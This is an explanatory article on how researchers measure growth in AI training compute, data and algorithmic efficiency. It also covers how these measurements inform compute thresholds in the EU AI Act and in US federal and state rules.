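# Trend analysis of AI compute, data and algorithms as policy research and as a career

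## How the growth of training compute is measured

Trend analysis of artificial intelligence is a branch of policy research that measures how much computation and data developers use to train AI systems, the price of chips, the efficiency of algorithms, and how fast each of these changes. Researchers collect the figures that developers publish, estimate those they keep secret, and fit growth rates to the combined data. The best-known organisation in the field is Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute founded in 2021, whose most prominent researchers have been Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu. Its public database covers more than 3,000 models, the oldest from 1950. The UK government and Stanford's AI Index cite its work.

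Policymakers want these numbers because the abilities of future models, their main concern, are hard to measure in advance. Inputs are easier to measure, since a large training run needs chips, electricity and money, all of which outsiders can count to some extent. Under some laws, whether the rules apply to a model also depends on the amount of computation used to train it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes computation, or "compute", as easier to quantify than data or algorithms, and most trend analysis starts there.

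A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) its developer uses to train it. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that analysts write them using powers of ten (10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros) and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train.

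### Estimating a single model

Few developers publish the training compute of their frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes how to work it out from either the model's architecture and training data or the hardware and the length of the training run.

The architecture method needs two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. To process one token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should then change costs roughly four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

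6 × (7×10¹⁰) × (1.5×10¹³) = 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP

Estimating training compute from a model's parameter count and number of training tokens works well when the developer publishes both. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train, and labels the estimate "high-precision". If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, the estimate counts only that fraction.

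The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice (the utilisation), and the time. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8×10⁶) ≈ 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation is the weak point of the estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. In the example, that range alone changes the estimate from 2.3×10²⁵ to 3.9×10²⁵. The analyst also has to know the number format, because a chip's peak speed is typically about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

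For many commercial models neither set of details is public, so Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores instead. Its analysts take models whose compute they know, fit a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and read off the compute that would match the unknown model's scores. They tested the procedure by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the procedure gave 4.6×10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10²⁴. A developer with unusually efficient methods gets high scores from little compute, so the procedure overestimates that developer's compute. For this reason, Epoch AI's analysts declined to apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. They also do not use it for "reasoning" models, which do extra computation when they answer.

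### From estimates to a doubling time

With enough estimates in hand, the analyst plots them against release dates. Exponential growth appears as a straight line if the vertical axis shows the logarithm of compute, so the analyst fits a line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (year)

The slope *b* is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year and doubles every 0.301/*b* years, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A slope of 0.7 means growth of 5× a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

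Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone models from 1952 to 2022 and fitted a trend line. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, show experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onward, which were too new for citation counts to mean much, the researchers used their own judgement. They expected most of their compute estimates to be right within a factor of about two. To account for this uncertainty, they refitted the line on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two. Random errors of that size hardly affect the trend in a series that spans nearly twenty orders of magnitude. However, an error that grows over the years would change the slope of the line, and resampling would not reveal it.

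The researchers found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. After 2010 it doubled about every 6 months. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, beginning with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Their training compute started 100 to 1,000 times above the main trend and doubled about every 10 months. The 10-month estimate is the weakest of these findings because it depends on 16 models, and its 95% interval runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months. The researchers also picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off to match, though moving the cut-off changed the doubling time only slightly. They wrote that the slower growth might be noise.

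Four years earlier, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, had reported a doubling time of 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues explained the difference by analysing different periods and groups within their own data.

| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 selection | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
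| All models | Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| All models | Sept 2012–Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Large models only | Sept 2015–Dec 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months | 16× |
| Large models only | Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months | 2.6× |

Over nearly the same years, the larger dataset shows almost the same growth rate that OpenAI found. OpenAI's period ended with a few game-playing systems that used extraordinary amounts of compute, and ending on a peak makes a trend line steeper. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5× the compute of AlphaGo Zero from 2017. This could mean that a single trend slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the explanation that OpenAI had mixed ordinary research models with a new class of corporate flagship projects, but they are not confident that the two classes are distinct.

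Extrapolations depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000 times if it doubles every 3.4 months, but about 1,500 times if it doubles every 5.7 months. Lohn and Musser used the faster figure to project training costs in 2022 and concluded that the growth could not last.

According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. "Frontier" models are those that were among the five largest by compute when released. A forecast made in 2022 from the ten-month doubling time for large models would have been far too low, at 2.3× a year. Using only the language models in the same 2022 dataset would have given a better forecast, since their training compute had been doubling every 4.8 months.

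### Where the growth comes from

Developers have increased training compute 5× a year by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and using better chips. Separate estimates from Epoch AI give a rough breakdown. Training costs rise 3.5× a year, and the computing power that a dollar's worth of chips delivers rises 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2×, close to the measured total. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 a year in the rise in cost, based on 38 large models, which leaves about 2.5× a year for the quantity of chips, measured by what they cost. The estimates cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck. Still, more than half of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) seems to come from buying more chips, so the trend depends heavily on how much investors will spend.

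Chip price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023 in constant dollars, but unevenly. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips grew to a majority of new spending. A correctly measured trend could therefore show stagnation if it ended in mid-2024 or rapid growth if it began then. The 49% average is a fair guide to growth over several chip generations, but a poor one to the next twelve months.

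Longer runs cannot keep adding to the growth of training compute indefinitely, because starting later lets a developer use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a certain date. An earlier start gives more days of computing but means using older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the value of a run of length *L* is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is highest at *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×. Then *g* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run wastes money, since a later start would have produced a better model by the same date.

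If run length keeps growing 1.4× a year, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centres. The calculation also assumes that developers can't add new chips during a run, but Epoch AI's analysts think they could with some engineering effort.

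### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

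*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the decrease to a shift from pretraining towards post-training. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, and its developer then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions in post-training. Until 2024 most language models took about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's round-number example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining.

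Epoch AI argues that applying the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have produced a better model, but that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale would have required many more experiments and more specially prepared data, while competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pretraining compute. GPT-6 would then probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

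The 5×-a-year trend tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best models. Epoch AI observes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest runs kept growing.

By convention, "training compute" covers the final training run but not experiments. According to Epoch AI, press reports suggest that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. It is also unclear whether a large model's compute should count towards a small model's total if the large model writes training text for the small one.

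### Checking the estimates against a disclosure

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates of training compute are. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. His remarks were reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The same day, his colleague Kaplan (2026) published the company's curve of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training stages.

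Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, took 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, with a plausible range of 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶, and labelled the estimate "speculative". Its estimate for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 5×10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish's disclosure concerns the following year's models, so it cannot prove either estimate wrong, but it does rule out a simple extrapolation. At 5× growth a year, a successor to Opus 4 twelve months later would have taken about 7.5×10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times the ceiling that McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 models. Anthropic had given an earlier hint in March 2025, when, according to a note on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though it added that future models would be much bigger.

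Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that training the Opus 4 series took 3×10²⁶ FLOP. He revised his assumptions in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had inferred the models' size partly from Anthropic's prices, assuming that its chips ran at 60–70% utilisation when serving customers. He now thought 40% was more likely, which lowered his estimate of the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also halved his guess at the amount of training text per parameter, from 120 tokens to 60. Each change is plausible, and together they reduce the result of the formula 6 × parameters × tokens about fourfold, from 3.0×10²⁶ to 7.3×10²⁵ FLOP.

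An error of that size is tolerable when estimating a growth rate. If the estimates at the end of a six-year series were all four times too high, the true growth rate would be about 4× a year instead of 5×. But estimates that far off cannot be used to decide whether a particular model is above or below 10²⁶ FLOP, and they can put the wrong models in a "top five by compute". Epoch AI had projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, counting from xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. That projection may still prove right, but most of the year's Claude models will not be above that threshold.

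The disclosure has large gaps. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶. Anthropic attached no figure to any named model. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the total includes post-training, but he gave no number for experiments or for the compute of any larger model that helped to train a smaller one. The ceiling also doesn't apply to other companies, since Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. More data may follow, at least on experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute among different uses, and gives a first snapshot of the company's own.

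## How data supply and algorithmic efficiency are estimated

Developers need text as well as chips to train models, and their datasets have grown almost as fast as their computing budgets. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 mostly on web pages linked from Reddit, a collection of about 9 billion tokens, as Patel and Han note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). Five years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, a figure estimated from the model's size and training compute. Datasets therefore grew roughly 4× a year, though this is a crude estimate because it uses only two models.

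Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared this growth with the stock of human-written text. In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), they forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In their 2024 revision, they dropped that distinction, estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages train models about as well as curated collections, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit.

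The 2022 deadline has passed and pretraining has not stalled. The later forecast is harder to judge because frontier developers rarely publish the size of their datasets, and they also train on synthetic data (text written by other models), which the forecast does not count. Growth of 4× a year from Llama 3.1 would bring datasets to 300 trillion tokens around September 2026, at the early end of the forecast's range. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can extend a dataset without making models worse. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining gains to run out, though they have no particular reason to think so.

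### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a result that took 4×10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has risen 4×. Analysts multiply training compute by the efficiency gain since a reference date to get effective compute. When compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15×. These gains also let smaller developers reach last year's frontier cheaply, and they weaken any legal limit fixed in FLOP.

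Efficiency has to be inferred from how well models perform. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and its data, and added time to it. In simplified form:

L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since the reference date. E is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, while A, B, α and β describe how quickly the rest shrinks as models and datasets grow. When *g* and *h* are zero, this is an ordinary scaling law. Positive values make each parameter and each token more effective every year. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year even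 if physical compute stays constant.

The fitted values imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 per year (1.8 to 5.3). Dozens of other equations that the researchers tried gave widely varying estimates. Larger models and datasets mattered more than better algorithms, accounting for 60–95% of the improvement in performance. Ho and colleagues warned that compute and algorithms had improved together throughout the period, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

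Parker Whitfill raised another problem in 2025. The equation assigns the same software quality to every model from the same date, whichever lab trained it. If the labs with the best software also train the largest models, the regression attributes some of the software's effect to compute and underestimates software progress, whereas it overestimates progress if the better software tends to be used in smaller models. Whitfill calculated that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the published one. Ho accepted the point in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

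### Following the cheapest model at each level

A simpler method avoids the equation and its assumptions about how loss depends on size. The analyst picks a capability level, such as a score on a benchmark, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draws a line through them. The slope is the rate of progress. However, each line is based on only a handful of models, and Ho found that some lines gave absurd rates, such as 30,000× a year.

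Aaron Scher, a researcher in AI governance, used this approach for 2023–2025 and got 16–60× a year, far above the figure from the scaling law. Critics objected that inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result. An inefficient model inflates the estimate most when it is the first to reach a capability level, because it sets the starting point of the line. If the line covers two years and its first model used four times the compute it needed, the total fall looks four times too large and the annual rate twice too large, so 60× should have been 30×. Waste on that scale is plausible, but to bring 16× a year down to 3×, the first model must have used about 28 times the compute it needed, which is much harder to believe of a leading lab.

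Small models trained on the output of larger ones can also steepen such a line, since the total doesn't include the larger model's compute. Whoever trains the small model does use less compute, but that is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can move, because somebody has to train the large model first.

Comparing just two models gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho reports that this difference implies a gain in algorithmic efficiency of 2–5× a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among other GPT models.

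### Testing the innovations one by one

All these estimates come from models that developers trained for other reasons. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments to find out which inventions had raised efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They estimated from Ho's 2024 paper that it had risen about 22,000× over that period.

They trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and swapped out one component at a time, such as the optimiser, the normalisation or the method of tracking word order. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave 21.7×, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9× because their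 effects partly overlap. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, added less than another 10×. So at small scale they could explain less than 100× of the 22,000×.

The missing gains seem to depend on scale. When the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Ho's review gives slightly different figures of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

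Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer's advantage is 352×. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule of training on more data for a given model size contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

This changes what the 8-month halving time means. In Ho's equation, efficiency improves over time, presumably because researchers keep inventing things. If most of the gain comes from a 2017 design whose advantage grows with compute, the trend would have continued for years with few new ideas as long as developers kept buying chips, and it would slow if they stopped. The halving time also applies only to large developers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved by perhaps 20× over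 the whole decade, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give.

Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design (which uses only part of the model for each token), efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over them stays at 2×.

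Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small for the figures that AI companies use internally. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company reruns its 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The gap between the two estimates is modest because compute only tripled between the measurements, whereas it grew by several orders of magnitude in a decade-long comparison with LSTMs. However, Davidson is guessing at how companies measure efficiency, and he has asked them to publish the figures.

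The weak point of the experiments is that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extending a curve by five orders of magnitude. A small error in the curve's slope becomes a large error in the result. If the Transformer's lead grows as compute to the power 0.2, it increases 10× over those five orders of magnitude; at a power of 0.3, it increases 32×. Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, as people have with Transformers, and that better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the lead grows with scale is fairly secure within the range they tested, but the figure of 352× is much less so.

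### How much comes from better data

Ho's best guess in 2026 is that efficiency rises about 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2–50×, though he says he might give a different number on another day. The estimate is well above the 2.8× a year that he and his colleagues published in 2024, which covered only pretraining. He also finds it hard to reconcile with what has changed inside the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, but their architectures don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

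Better data may account for much of the difference, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic text aimed at particular skills, and they spend billions of dollars on this data. A model can also learn from a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated with 3% of the training compute.

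Patel and Han measured the contribution of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, trained models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0×, and six years of better models raised it 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

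That is far below 10×, probably in part because the experiment excludes post-training and the big labs' private datasets. The small scale of the runs may explain less of the gap, at least for the model recipes, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the post-2017 Transformer changes they tested gave about the same gain at every size. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also think model research has contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, which a comparison at equal compute can't measure.

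### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Outsiders have had to estimate efficiency from benchmark scores and guesses about compute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a more direct measurement, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use the measure to agree on common safety limits.

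Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how a model's loss is calculated. The model assigns a probability to each correct token in a text it has not seen, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.5 therefore means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

The evaluation nonprofit METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. A forecast made at the end of 2025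 by extending the earlier line would have missed the acceleration. Its size is less certain than its existence, because METR now gives a range of four to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Some of the break may come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That could make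 the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and exaggerate the contrast, but it could not produce a sudden fall in 2026.

A pseudonymous LessWrong user offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) and faults METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it put two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity into its models at once, so the slow line was the anomaly. The data fit this explanation rather well, because GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI had released in early 2025. Part of the steep fall therefore only brought the company back to a level it had already reached.

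Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply, gives some support to this account. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers see a faster fall in 2026 there too, but it is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. But if the fall did speed up at Anthropic, catching up cannot explain it. The two companies test on different text, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

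Neither METR's index of general capability nor Epoch AI's shows a matching break in early 2026. To explain this, three METR researchers suggest in a note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that improvements in this raise benchmark scores but barely change pretraining loss. If so, OpenAI's models would have improved mainly in one way before 2026 and more in the other since. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished update.

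Pretraining loss seems to miss a large part of what makes newer models better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration in capability to the arrival of reasoning models, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was barely changing. Among reasoning models with openly available weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the group's frontier (95% interval 35–75%), according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

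The most useful missing number is the training compute for each point. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI would simply have trained them with more compute, much as gw supposes. If their loss were below the old curve at the same compute, OpenAI's data or algorithms would have improved, and the distance between the curves would measure the improvement.

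## Compute thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model or its developer. The main laws that use one set it at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Trend data helps lawmakers estimate how many models each threshold will cover and how soon it will be out of date.

### What the rules say

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than that amount of compute. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article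 51* shows.

Developers can contest the presumption with evidence about a model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users or access to tools, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

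The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

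In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the 10²⁶ threshold into state law. Both states apply their strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

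| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports on new models, incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
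| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework, incident reports | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Compute as a first filter

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, which is only loosely related to its training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) still argues for using compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then decide what to require of each one based on tests of its capabilities. Regulators in other fields already use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

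Timing is a large part of Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds. A big training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has to plan its compute in advance and can report it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Because training costs rise with compute, a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million in 2024 and 10²⁶ at about $70 million.

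They admit that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually means greater capability, and greater capability usually means greater risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. Because the measure is crude, they argue that it should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator and running tests, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that the tests show to be unnecessary.

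### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years.

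Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives a regulator time to adjust the threshold, and that at any given moment a developer can't simply cut compute without losing capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that frontier language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. That argument was good in the GPT-4 era but is weaker now that OpenAI has replaced GPT-4.5 with a model that very likely took less compute to train.

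Hooker's objection about computation during use has also become stronger. A model can write out long chains of reasoning, produce many answers and keep the best, or use documents that a user supplies, and none of this adds to its training compute. Both papers cite an estimate that improvements made after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower as a safety margin, and testing models with these improvements included. They doubted that such techniques would let a model skip several generations of scaling, partly because some of them work better in larger models.

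A tenfold margin doesn't cover the top of that range. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 6×10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 1.2×10²⁶. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that thresholds were fine for a temporary reporting rule but probably ineffective for anything that imposes costs on developers. This overlaps with Heim and Koessler's position, since they also want compute to trigger mainly reporting and testing. The essay also warned that spreading training across many sites would make it harder for cloud providers to verify the total compute used.

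Hooker argues that the measure doesn't specify whose compute counts when one company continues training another's model, or whether regulators should add up the compute of several models that work together in one product. *Training Compute Thresholds* answers that the exact method is not critical because frontier compute grows about fourfold a year. That may be true of the trend, but it is little help to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

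A recital of the EU's AI Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards a model's compute total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. The first reason is weaker for reasoning models, whose developers use far more compute for post-training. Developers can still stay below a threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the main threats to fixed thresholds. Even if the small model's total includes the compute used to generate its training text, that is usually far less than the compute used to train the large model.

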